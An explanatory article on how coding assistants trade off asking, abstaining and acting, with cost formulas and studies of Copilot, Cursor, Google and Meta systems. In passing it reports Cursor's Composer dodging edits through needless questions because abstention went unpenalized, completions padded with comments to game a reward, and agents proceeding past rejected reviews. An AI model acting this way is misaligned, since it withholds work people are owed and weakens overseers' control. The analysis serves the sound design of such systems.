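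In Anthropic's own data, by contrast, Claude Code asked questions more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues note that the rate of questions in their data is much lower than in Anthropic's. The two studies cover different groups of users and may count questions differently. Neither shows how many more questions would have been worth asking.

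The reasons users interrupt give a rough idea of what a clarifying question could gain. In Anthropic's data, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which an earlier question might have drawn out. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns and new users in 5%, but experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often.

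Models differ widely in how readily they ask. Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions of office tasks with information removed, and told the models that something might be missing and that they could ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the run, respectively, which is too late for most of the benefit of learning the goal on MCP-Atlas. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which is harsh because every task had information missing.

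Of the 203 coding-agent users surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 57% want the agent to pause when instructions are ambiguous, and 65% want it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. These preferences fit the formula, since a question is worth more when the agent is less sure or an error would do more harm.

Frequent requests may also get careless replies. In the same survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Approving a command is different from answering a question about requirements, but a developer who replies "dollars" without checking can do more harm than one who doesn't reply.

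Fang and colleagues ran two coding agents, OpenHands and Claude Code, both using Qwen3.8-27B, on the 80 tasks that needed no clarification. OpenHands asked at least one unnecessary question on 32.5% of them and Claude Code on 5%. But Claude Code was no better at finding gaps in the incomplete tasks, where it asked only 6% of the necessary questions and OpenHands asked 8%.

### What simulated users leave out

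The experiments measure how much an answer helps under favourable conditions. Gulati and colleagues supplied the correct fact at a chosen moment. The simulated users in the other tests reply at once, never lose their train of thought and don't tire of questions. None of the experiments measured how much an interruption disrupts a person's work, so each company still has to estimate *Q* for itself.

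Simulated users may also know more than real ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full bug report contained the answer, but acknowledged that a real user may know less or more than the report says. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked each of the client's 4,418 replies and sent 561 back for revision. About 300 of those first drafts were wrong, so at least 7% of replies would have misled the coding agent without the check, even though the client had the full requirements. That is more than half the 12% rate at which asking about the late fee stops being worthwhile.

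The simulated client's requirements also never change, which favours early questions. Real users often work out what they want along the way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified a task in full at the start and refined their requests later. The unit of a database column is fixed when the work begins, so the assistant should ask about it at the start. But a developer who decides how to word the fee only after seeing a draft invoice can't answer a question about the wording beforehand.

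## Deployed systems: thresholds in code completion and automated repair

Published thresholds for code completion are as low as 15 or 25%, far below the 87% in the late fee example. A programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion in a second or two, so these thresholds account for little more than the distraction. Repair systems filter more strictly because somebody has to read every patch.

### Cursor Tab's 25% threshold

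Cursor trains its completion model, Tab, on programmers' reactions to its suggestions. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, showing the suggestion earns an average of

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive when *p* is above 25%. Compared with an accepted suggestion, showing nothing loses 0.75 and a rejected suggestion loses 1, so a rejected suggestion is only 1.33 times as bad as showing nothing.

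Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so the model presumably learns to recognize when acceptance is likely enough. It doesn't calculate a score and compare it with 25%. Training requires users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours. The real reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code, so the product's actual threshold may differ from 25%.

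The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if programmers used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70.

GitHub has also made Copilot more selective about its next edit suggestions, which predict a programmer's next change to existing code. It tuned the thresholds and added training examples in which the right response was no edit. The November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions with a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions fell by only about 4%. Some developers had instead asked for suggestions to appear sooner and more often.

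### The 15% filter in early Copilot

An early version of Copilot used a separate filter to decide whether to request a suggestion from the model. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar reverse-engineered version 1.57 of the editor extension and found that it computed a "contextual filter score" and, by default, requested no suggestion when the score was below 15%. The score seemed to come from logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. The 11 features included the programming language, whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and the last character before the cursor. A closing parenthesis lowered the score, probably because the code before it is often complete.

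It is unclear what GitHub trained the score to predict. Jackson and colleagues guess that it was the chance that a user would accept a suggestion. If so, a 15% threshold implies a cost ratio of about 1.18. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* confirms that Copilot filtered suggestions by context and attributes a 6% relative rise in acceptance to an improved filter, but it gives no threshold.

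### When a suggestion saves time

A threshold can also come from the programmer's time. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, compare the time a programmer spends with and without a suggestion. Showing it is worthwhile only if

*p* ≥ (checking time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time)

Writing time is how long the programmer takes to write the code after rejecting the suggestion, and editing time is how long they take to adapt it after accepting. If checking takes 4 seconds, writing takes 30, editing takes 10, and the programmer doesn't have to wait, the threshold is 4/(30 − 10), or 20%.

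The researchers had two weeks of Copilot usage records from 535 programmers at Microsoft, who saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. The researchers could not predict checking time well enough to use the full formula, so they predicted only acceptance. Before Copilot generates a suggestion, one model decides, if it can, whether to show it. A second model decides the remaining cases after the suggestion is generated, using the suggestion itself.

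On held-out data, this method could hide 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. If the second model made every decision, the method could hide 52.9% of suggestions, 91.3% of which had been rejected. Since programmers accepted 22.5% of all suggestions in these data, the first setting would hide about 6% of the suggestions they accepted and the second about 20%. The paper estimates that the second setting would raise the acceptance rate to 45.6%, but its formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances. The other figures imply a rate of about 38%.

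The evaluation used past sessions, so it doesn't show whether programmers would have finished their work sooner. Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing. In a smaller dataset from 21 programmers, knowing their current activity, such as thinking or reading documentation, raised prediction accuracy from 62% to 84%.

### Why acceptance is a poor target

Mozannar and colleagues warn that rewarding acceptance can make suggestions worse. They took correct solutions to 164 short programming problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used a model trained on programmers' choices to predict which fragment programmers would be most likely to accept. When the prompt contained at least one line of the solution, the fragment with the highest predicted chance of acceptance came from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems, and was just the first token in at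 least 40. A short fragment is less likely to contain anything the programmer dislikes, but it also saves less work. The model's training data covered only Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short themselves, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimizes for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code. This measure needed safeguards too, because an early training run produced long completions padded with comments.

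Rejected suggestions can still be useful. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) give the example of a suggestion that has the wrong arguments but reminds the programmer of the right function. They trained their filter to allow suggestions where programmers had requested one with a key press, even if the programmers then rejected it.

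The biggest weakness of acceptance as a signal for abstention is that programmers accept code before many errors appear. A programmer may accept `amount + 25` because it looks right, and Cursor's illustrative reward would be 0.75 whether the column held dollars or cents. Checking whether the code is still there helps only if the check comes late enough. The version of Copilot that Thakkar examined last checked ten minutes after acceptance, but the wrong late fee went unnoticed for six weeks.

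Mozannar and colleagues' formula has no term for such errors, but one is easy to add. Suppose one in 20 accepted suggestions contains an error that the programmer would not have made alone, and each error takes five minutes to repair later. Repairs then add an average of 15 seconds per accepted suggestion, so the threshold in the earlier example rises from 4/20, or 20%, to 4/(20 − 15), or 80%. If each repair takes seven minutes, the average suggestion takes more time than it saves, even if the programmer is certain to accept it.

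A company needs to estimate correctness separately from acceptance, at least for code where errors have serious consequences. Raising the acceptance threshold isn't enough, because developers can accept incorrect suggestions.

Ignoring the cost of abstaining makes an agent abstain too often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Its editing rate fell until Cursor changed the reward. If abstaining has no cost, the threshold in Chow's rule is 1, so an agent should act only when it is certain.

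### Google's two filters for automated repair

Cambronero and colleagues tested Google's repair system on three sets of bugs from the company's code. The first set had 174 bugs reported by people. The second had 198 null-pointer bugs, which crash a program when it tries to use an object that doesn't exist. The third had 50 bugs found by automated checking tools, including memory errors and conflicts between parts of a program running at the same time.

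The first filter runs before a repair starts. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicts "success" or "failure" from the bug report, and the system abstains if the probability of "success" is below 0.5. The prompt lists five signs of a promising bug, such as a fix that is likely to be small or a report that points to the exact code. The researchers applied this filter only to human-reported bugs because the other reports already contained the technical detail an agent needs.

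The second filter, validation, discards finished patches that break the build, fail existing tests, or come from a run whose last test failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the bug report and original code to write a specification for a correct fix, and judges the patch against it. If the model approves the patch, the token probabilities of its response provide a confidence score. The system can show every approved patch, or only those with scores at or above the 75th or 90th percentile. Using the specification reduced the share of wrong patches the model approved from 64% to 28%.

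The agent tried to repair each of the 174 human-reported bugs 20 times. An attempt succeeded if the patch passed a hidden test that reproduced the bug. The success rate was 0.11 without filters, 0.21 with abstention alone, and 0.29 with validation alone at the 90th percentile.

The table shows the results of combining the filters. Its last two columns give the expected numbers of right and wrong patches if the system shows one patch for each remaining bug.

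| Filters | Success among patches shown | Bugs left | Bugs lost | Right patches | Wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 174 | 0 | 20 | 154 |
| Abstention only | 0.21 | 39 | 135 | 8 | 31 |
| Abstention and positive verdict | 0.29 | 33 | 141 | 10 | 23 |
| Abstention and 75th percentile | 0.35 | 25 | 149 | 9 | 16 |
| Abstention and 90th percentile | 0.53 | 12 | 162 | 6 | 6 |

Abstention mostly removed bugs the agent never fixed, but it kept only about 17 of the 47 bugs, out of 174, that the agent had fixed at least once in 20 attempts. Attempts on the bugs that passed the 0.5 threshold succeeded only 21% of the time, so the threshold didn't correspond to even odds. Validation also withheld many good patches. It showed a successful patch 54% of the time when it required only a positive verdict, 36% at the 75th percentile and 16% at the 90th.

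Adding abstention gave better results than validation alone, even though both filters read the bug report. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to judge favorably once it has seen a patch, while the abstention filter mainly reflects the quality of the report. The reviewing agents that overestimated finished patches on SWE-bench Pro may have had the same weakness.

One wrong patch passed even the 90th-percentile filter. According to the bug report, amounts should appear without decimals in a particular case, but the agent removed the decimals everywhere. The specification Gemini wrote also left out that condition, so the patch matched the specification.

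For null-pointer bugs, a patch succeeded if the code's owner or a researcher judged it correct. The success rate was 0.38 with only build and test checks. Adding validation by a model raised it to 0.46 with a 75th-percentile filter and 0.62 with a 90th-percentile filter. For the 50 bugs from checking tools, which came with tests that reproduced them, the 90th-percentile filter raised the rate from 0.50 to 0.62. But even without model validation, reviewers who looked at four patches that passed the test would find at least one correct patch for 74% of these bugs.

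Cambronero and colleagues leave the effort of reviewing a patch and the value of a fix to future work, so their results don't show which setting is best. Suppose a correct patch saves a developer two hours and a wrong one takes 20 minutes to read and reject. Based on the figures in the table, showing patches without filters would result in a net loss of about 12 hours. Abstaining with the 75th-percentile filter would save the most time, a net gain of about 12 hours. If rejecting a wrong patch took 40 minutes, the 90th-percentile filter would be best, saving 9 hours.

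These totals assume that reviewers catch every wrong patch. If they miss one in 20 and each missed error wastes 100 hours, a wrong patch wastes an extra 5 hours on average. Even the strictest setting would then lose about 17 hours, and the company should show none of these patches until it has better filters or reviews.

### Systems that count the harm of an error

OpenAI's automated code reviewer follows a rule that includes the cost of a bug. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want its comments to maximize

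P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a developer spends 5 minutes checking a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 5. If a missed bug would waste 20 minutes later, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 40% sure (10/25). If the bug would waste an hour, about 15% is enough (10/65). More harmful errors lower the threshold for a reviewer, because withholding a comment may let the error through, but raise it for an assistant that writes code.

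Meta uses the risk of a production incident to decide which code changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which scores each change for this risk. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with 20% of changes from most AI tools and 50% from automated tasks with good safety records. A language model must also approve the change with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Changes that fail any check go to a person.

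These cut-offs vary with potential harm, but they are percentiles, so they have the same weakness as fixed coverage and don't specify what chance of an incident Meta accepts.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These changes are reverted at one third the rate of other changes and cause incidents at one fiftieth the rate. This doesn't show that automated review is safer than human review, because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes cause 60% of incidents. Those changes would be 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause an incident, even before anyone had reviewed them.

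### Judges tuned on merge decisions

A company can use its own records to tune the model that decides which patches to show. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, November 2026) did this at Meta for a judge that screens changes from a performance-optimization agent. The method rewrites the judge's instructions so that its verdicts better match whether developers had merged or abandoned past changes.

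Before this tuning, a second model, the teacher, reads each past change and its outcome. If nothing in the change explains the outcome, the teacher abstains and the method drops that example. Keeping such examples might train the judge to reject good code that somebody abandoned for an unrelated reason.

On 17 recent changes held out for testing, tuning raised the judge's agreement with the outcomes from 0.16 to 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With so few changes, the true gain could be close to zero. A larger set of 43 changes includes 26 that the researchers also used to choose the final instructions. On this set, the tuned judge passed 18 of 20 merged changes, up from 12, but still passed 11 of 23 abandoned ones, down from 12. Coverage therefore rose from 56% to 67%, and selective risk fell from 50% to 38% if every abandoned change counts as an error. On 16 changes from an older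 version of the agent's workflow, the judge did better before tuning, so a company would have to repeat the tuning as its agents change.

The teacher abstained on 60% of changes that developers had abandoned after review, but only 5.5% of merged ones. Reviewers' comments show that some of the abandoned changes were duplicates or had been replaced by other work. In a separate experiment that used hidden tests to judge patches, the teacher abstained on 12 of 13 failing patches because they looked correct. Engineers who reviewed a sample of patches without knowing the results also missed nearly all the failures.

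Merge and rejection decisions in public repositories are similarly unreliable labels for the quality of an agent's code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons such as inactivity or duplication, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Of 364 merged pull requests, 15.4% had needed feedback or direct changes from reviewers, so a merge doesn't always mean the agent's original code was good enough.

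A more precise label is the share of an agent's lines that remain in the final merged version. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, found that a judge trained on this measure was better at telling good work from bad than one trained on merge decisions. Judges trained only on benchmark tasks were no better than chance at predicting real outcomes, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.48. But both labels are fixed at merge time, so neither reflects errors that people find later.

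## Building a policy from uncertain costs and imperfect scores

Suppose one wrong change in five reaches production. A wrong late fee then costs 3.55 times as much as an abstention under the low estimate of what production errors cost, and 22.35 times as much under the high estimate. The resulting thresholds are 0.72 and 0.96, and the company has to act before it knows which estimate is right.

### Averaging costs instead of thresholds

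If both estimates seem equally likely, the company can set the threshold from the average error cost, because the expected cost of answering, (1 − *p*) × *E*, is proportional to *E*. The average is (3.55 + 22.35)/2 = 12.95, which gives a threshold of 1 − 1/12.95, or 0.92. Averaging the two thresholds instead would give 0.84, which is too low.

If a patch has a confidence of 0.88, delivering it has an expected cost of 0.12 × 3.55 = 0.43 units on the low estimate and 0.12 × 22.35 = 2.68 on the high one. The average is 1.55, more than the 1 unit that abstaining costs, so the assistant should abstain. Averaging the two estimates' thresholds instead gives 0.84, and the assistant would deliver the patch. That threshold corresponds to an error cost of 6.13, less than half the average of the two estimates.

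The two estimates need not have equal weight:

| Chance that the high estimate is right | Average error cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.55 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 5.43 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 8.25 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 12.95 | 0.92 |
| 100% | 22.35 | 0.96 |

Someone who is 90% sure that production errors have a low cost should still use a threshold of 0.82. If the cost of abstaining is also uncertain, the company should average each cost separately and divide one average by the other.

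It may also be worth finding out what wrong invoices cost. At a confidence of 0.90, the assistant abstains under the averaged rule, at a cost of 1 unit. If the company knew that the low estimate was right, the assistant would deliver the patch instead, at an expected cost of 0.36 units. There is an even chance that the low estimate is right, so knowing the answer would save about 0.32 units per patch on average. If a unit is one hour and there are 100 such patches, the company could spend up to 32 hours investigating and still break even.

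### Planning for the worst case

A more cautious company might choose the option whose worst possible cost is lowest. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) studies this rule when the costs are known only as a set of possible cost tables. The best worst-case classifier is either the best one for a single table or the best worst-case choice for a pair of tables. For the late fee, only the error cost is in dispute, so the worst case is always the high estimate and the threshold is 0.96.

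If the two estimates are equally likely, this rule is slightly too strict. It loses at most 0.42 units on any patch, compared with 1.11 for the threshold of 0.84. Its weakness is that the highest estimate of the error cost sets the threshold, however unlikely that estimate is. If one engineer suggests a cost of 200, the threshold becomes 0.995.

A less extreme rule minimizes the largest regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. At a confidence of 0.92, answering would cost 0.73 units more than abstaining if the high estimate is right and 0.73 less if the low one is. The largest regret is therefore the same for both choices, so the rule sets the threshold at 0.92, as equal weights do. In general, the rule uses the midpoint of the range of error costs, so a company can apply it without assigning probabilities within that range.

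The full worst-case rule makes more sense for a loss the company could not survive. Averaging costs works well over many small decisions, but a company that loses its only copy of the customer records may go out of business before later decisions can make up for the loss.

### Four policies on three tasks

Suppose a coding assistant working on late fees must also decide whether to write a throwaway script that renames some files and whether to delete a database column that looks unused. Abstaining takes one hour of a developer's time in each case. A wrong script takes 1.2 hours, because the developer sees the mistake within minutes and then does the job by hand. A wrong deletion takes 1,000 hours. The assistant's confidence is 0.80 for the script, 0.70 for the late fee and 0.97 for the deletion.

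The table shows what the assistant does under four policies and the expected cost in hours. The last two policies keep the second policy's thresholds and add a safeguard.

| Policy | Script | Late fee | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 0.92 | Abstain, 1.00 | Abstain, 1.00 | Act, 30.00 |
| Thresholds set by consequence | Act, 0.24 | Abstain, 1.00 | Abstain, 1.00 |
| The same, with a required check | Act, 0.34 | Act, 0.18 | Abstain, 1.50 |
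| The same, with small, reversible steps | Act, 0.34 | Abstain, 1.00 | Act, 0.59 |

A single threshold needs only one estimate of the cost ratio, but here it blocks a harmless script and permits a dangerous deletion. Raising it above 0.97 would stop the deletion, but the assistant would then do nothing, for a total loss of 3 hours.

Setting thresholds by consequence gives 0.17 for the script, 0.92 for the late fee and 0.999 for the deletion. This requires a rough error cost for each class of work and confidence scores that mean the same thing in every class. The company also needs a reliable way to sort tasks into classes. Sorting by what an action does, such as deleting data, is safer than sorting by how the request describes it. The company's own software should compare each score with the threshold.

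A required check works best for the late fee. Reading the payment code takes three minutes and, in this example, raises the assistant's confidence to 0.99. Somebody has to know which fact is in doubt and where to find it, but the policy can work without a confidence score. For instance, the rule could be to write the fee only when the payment code shows the unit. If the repository doesn't contain the fact, the assistant asks the developer instead, preferably before the work begins. For the deletion, however, half an hour of searching the code and recent database queries raises the confidence only to 0.995, which is still below 0.999.

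The check also has to be able to stop the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a book-length survey of how to run such systems, notes that an agent can still proceed after an advisory review records a rejection. An effective gate makes the rejected action impossible.

For the deletion, the best policy is to lower the error cost by having the assistant rename the column and wait 30 days before deleting it. If a program tries to use the column during that time, the program fails, and a developer restores the name in 3 hours. Suppose this reveals 99% of mistakes, and the other 1% involve programs that don't run in those 30 days, such as an annual tax report. The error cost falls from 1,000 to 12.97 hours (0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1,000), so a confidence of 0.97 is enough to proceed. Renaming the column adds 0.2 hours.

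This policy relies little on the confidence score, but it requires knowing how quickly mistakes appear and whether the undo works. In a database incident that Jarmak describes, the same failure could reach both the main data and the backups, so the backups offered no protection. A warning in the agent's prompt does not limit what the agent can delete.

For the late fee, reversibility helps less. Suppose the accounts department checks a few draft invoices before any go out and catches nine in ten of the errors that would otherwise reach customers. The error cost drops from 12.95 to 4.31 and the threshold falls to 0.77, which is still above the assistant's 70% confidence. Choosing the best policy for each task gives a total of 1.01 hours, compared with 2.24 for the tiered thresholds alone.

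### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

If confidence scores aren't true probabilities, a company can instead choose a threshold using its own past patches that somebody has established to be right or wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a method that only needs the scores to rank the cases. It keeps selective risk, the error rate among the cases the model answers, below a chosen limit with a chosen level of statistical confidence.

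Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled patches and wants at least 95% confidence that no more than 5% of delivered patches are wrong. The method sorts the patches by score and tests the middle score as the threshold. If 20 of the top 500 are wrong, the observed error rate is 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, so the method tests a stricter threshold. If 3 of the top 250 are wrong, the upper bound on the true rate is a little over 4%, so it tests a looser one. It repeats this about ten times, halving the range at each step.

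The upper bound is the largest error rate *b* that is still compatible with the results. With *k* errors among *n* accepted patches, it solves

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = *δ*, summed from *j* = 0 to *k*

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true rate is *b*, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Each of the ten steps is another opportunity for a lucky result, so the method divides *δ* among them, using 0.5% at each step instead of 5%.

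Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on image classifiers. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they used about 5,000 labelled images to set the threshold. With an error limit of 1% and 99.9% confidence, the classifier answered 79% of new images and got 0.92% of those wrong, compared with about 6.5% when it answered every image. The error rate stayed within the bound in all the tests they report. However, if the scores rank the cases badly, the best bound the method can find may be far above the limit.

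### How many cases a high threshold needs

With no errors among *n* accepted cases, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)ⁿ = *δ*. For 95% confidence, *b* is about 3/*n*, so certifying an error rate of 1% takes about 300 accepted cases with no errors. The table applies this to the cost ratios used so far.

| Cost ratio | Highest acceptable error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
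|---|---|---|---|
| 7.65 | 13% | 22 | 35 |
| 12.95 | 7.7% | 38 | 60 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

These numbers count only accepted cases, so an assistant that answers 40% of the time needs 750 labelled patches to produce 300. They also assume that the company fixed the threshold before looking at the results. If it instead uses the results to choose among ten thresholds, the requirement for 1% rises from about 300 to about 530.

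A good assistant can easily fail the test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing 300 accepted patches without an error. Unnoticed errors can also let a bad assistant pass.

For the column deletion, which has a cost ratio of 1,000, a company would need about 3,000 successful deletions to justify the threshold. Few companies delete that many columns, so the practical choices are to leave the decision to a person or make the deletion reversible.

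### Guarantees for generated code

Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, apply this kind of guarantee to programs. They label each program by running it on automatically generated inputs and comparing the results with those of a known correct solution. In one test, GPT-4o was wrong on 43% of programming problems. With the error limit set at 30%, the method delivered 34% of the programs, and 22% of those were wrong.

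The definition of a right program is lenient, since a program has to match the correct solution on only about 65% of the generated inputs. If two thirds of the test invoices were not overdue, a program that adds 25 cents instead of $25 to overdue invoices could count as right. Labeling programs also requires a correct solution for each past task, although the default score does not need one for a new task. The method could not meet a 20% limit with one of the other scores, apparently the model's own stated confidence.

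CodeRefuser, the method in *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (May 2026), decides whether to accept a task by comparing many attempts at it. The model writes 64 programs and 64 tests. Some tests contain invalid inputs, so the method first discards those that crash many of the programs or produce widely scattered results. It then groups the programs that give identical outputs on the remaining tests. One version abstains if the largest group contains too small a share of the programs.

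The method sets the cut-offs using past tasks with reliable tests. For each combination of cut-offs, it checks whether the results on those tasks rule out a risk above the limit, adjusting for the number of combinations it tries. By default, the limit is 0.2 and the confidence level is 90%.

This risk can be lower than the error rate of delivered patches. A task counts as a failure only when three randomly chosen programs are all wrong, so a task on which half the 64 programs are wrong has a risk of only 12%. A task can stay within the 20% limit even if 58% of single attempts fail. Refused tasks also count as zero risk in the average, so if the method refuses 30% of tasks, the average risk among those it accepts can be as high as 0.2/0.7, or 29%. A company that delivers one patch per task would have to set *k*, the number of attempts, to 1 and calculate the risk over accepted tasks only.

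The researchers tested CodeRefuser on short Python problems with four open models. On the MBPP benchmark, keeping Qwen2.5-Coder within the limit meant refusing about 30% of tasks with CodeRefuser and more than 80% with a score based on token probabilities. By the paper's own standard, only about half of CodeRefuser's refusals for that model were justified, because the model could do the other tasks. For the other three models, 66 to 79% of refusals were justified.

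The guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, and the grouping assumes that each input has one correct output. The paper's report of no significant decline when the cut-offs came from MBPP and the new tasks from HumanEval is true for most of the models, but for Qwen2.5-Coder the share of justified refusals fell from 73% to 41%.

### What an average leaves open

These guarantees control only an average, as does any limit on selective risk, although *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* describes its guarantee as applying to any single task.

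Suppose an assistant delivers 300 patches. 290 change on-screen wording and are always right, and the other 10 change payment code and each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The expected error rate is 2 in 300, or 0.7%, which is within a 1% limit. But if an error costs 12.95 units, the assistant would still withhold all ten payment patches under Chow's rule, because delivering each one costs 2.6 units on average and withholding it costs 1.

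Certifying payment code separately would catch this, but at five accepted payment patches a week, collecting 300 takes more than a year. A faster check is to look at the patches that only just cleared the threshold. If 20% of those are wrong, the threshold is too low for payment code, even if the overall average looks good.

A limit on errors can also force the assistant to abstain very often. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least abstention that any method can achieve. If a share *μ* of all answers is wrong and the limit is *α*, the assistant must withhold at least

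(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of its answers. For an assistant that is wrong 30% of the time and a limit of 10%, the minimum is 22%. That requires scores that put every wrong answer below every right one. The informed assistant in the earlier example had to withhold 50% to reach the same limit, so imperfect ranking more than doubled its abstentions.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) argues that an operator needs guarantees on three numbers together: the error rate among accepted cases, the share of cases accepted, and the net benefit after the cost of handing cases over. If only the error rate is limited, an assistant can meet the limit by accepting almost no cases.

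### Three objections

One objection to cost-based thresholds is that nobody knows the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot, where it is hard to say what a wrong decision or a handover to the driver should cost. They set a limit on the error rate instead, but someone still has to choose that limit. *MOBA* (2019) notes that some methods that don't need a full set of costs still need the costs of different errors or their ratio.

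The company also needs to know only whether the cost of an error is above or below a limit, not its exact value. Charoenphakdee and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. At a confidence of *p*, answering is worthwhile if the error cost is below 1/(1 − *p*) times the cost of abstaining. At 0.98, that limit is 50 times, so both sides of the late fee dispute would deliver the patch. At 0.60, it is 2.5 times, so both would withhold it. They disagree only when confidence is between 0.72 and 0.96.

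Others worry that an assistant that often abstains will drive developers to a worse tool. The cost of abstaining should include this risk. Suppose that after one abstention in five, the developer pastes the task into a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, and each wrong answer costs the usual 12.95 units. The cost of abstaining rises from 1 to 1.84 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 12.95), and the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.86. If this happened after every abstention, the threshold would fall to 0.60, and the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the chatbot.

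A company can estimate the real share by checking how many withheld tasks soon come back as code from another tool. It can also put the required checks at the merge, where they apply to code from any tool, so developers gain less by switching.

The overall success rate can settle some cases even when the score cannot rank patches at all, so a third objection, that a weak score makes thresholds arbitrary, is only partly right. An assistant that is right 70% of the time should write every throwaway script, where the threshold is 0.17, and decline to write any late-fee code, where it is 0.92.

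A weak score is also hard to improve with more computation. He and colleagues found no measurable gain from comparing 20 programs instead of 10, or from running them on 1,000 inputs instead of 10. Three programs and three inputs already gave an AUROC of 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini, in about two seconds. Kotte combined several scores for tasks such as extracting names and answering questions, but this raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average and never certified a case that the best single score could not. New information, such as the contents of the payment code, is more likely to help.

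### When the model or the codebase changes

A threshold set from labelled cases is specific to one model and one kind of code. Scores often don't carry over to another model, so a company that switches models should set its thresholds again. It can do this by running the new model on saved past tasks with known outcomes. This takes hours instead of months, but the results may look too good if the new model's training data included the published fixes.

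The codebase can change too, as when a company that built web pages starts building a payment system. Kotte set thresholds on one collection of texts and applied them to another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. These transfers were hard, with the models wrong on at least 40% of the new material. Adjusting the threshold after each result did no better. However, the formula printed in the paper lowers the threshold after an error when it should raise it, so this is weak evidence against such adjustments.

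A method that was also given the right answers for withheld cases stayed within the limit in all 16 transfers. Kotte proves that a method that receives results only for the answers it delivers cannot guarantee the limit under every possible change, unless it never answers. Somebody should therefore also test or review some of a coding assistant's withheld patches, perhaps one in twenty.

The new model can start with little freedom until enough results come in. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within each class of action. Success in one class does not count as evidence for another, so a good record on log messages would not entitle the assistant to change late fees. Some actions always need a person's approval.

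The company should also watch for a rise in the error rate among delivered patches. If the rate jumps from 1% to 5%, there is a 95% chance of at least one error in the next 60 patches. Tests and reviewers may find it the same day, but if the error leaves $24.75 off each invoice, the assistant may deliver hundreds more patches before anyone notices.
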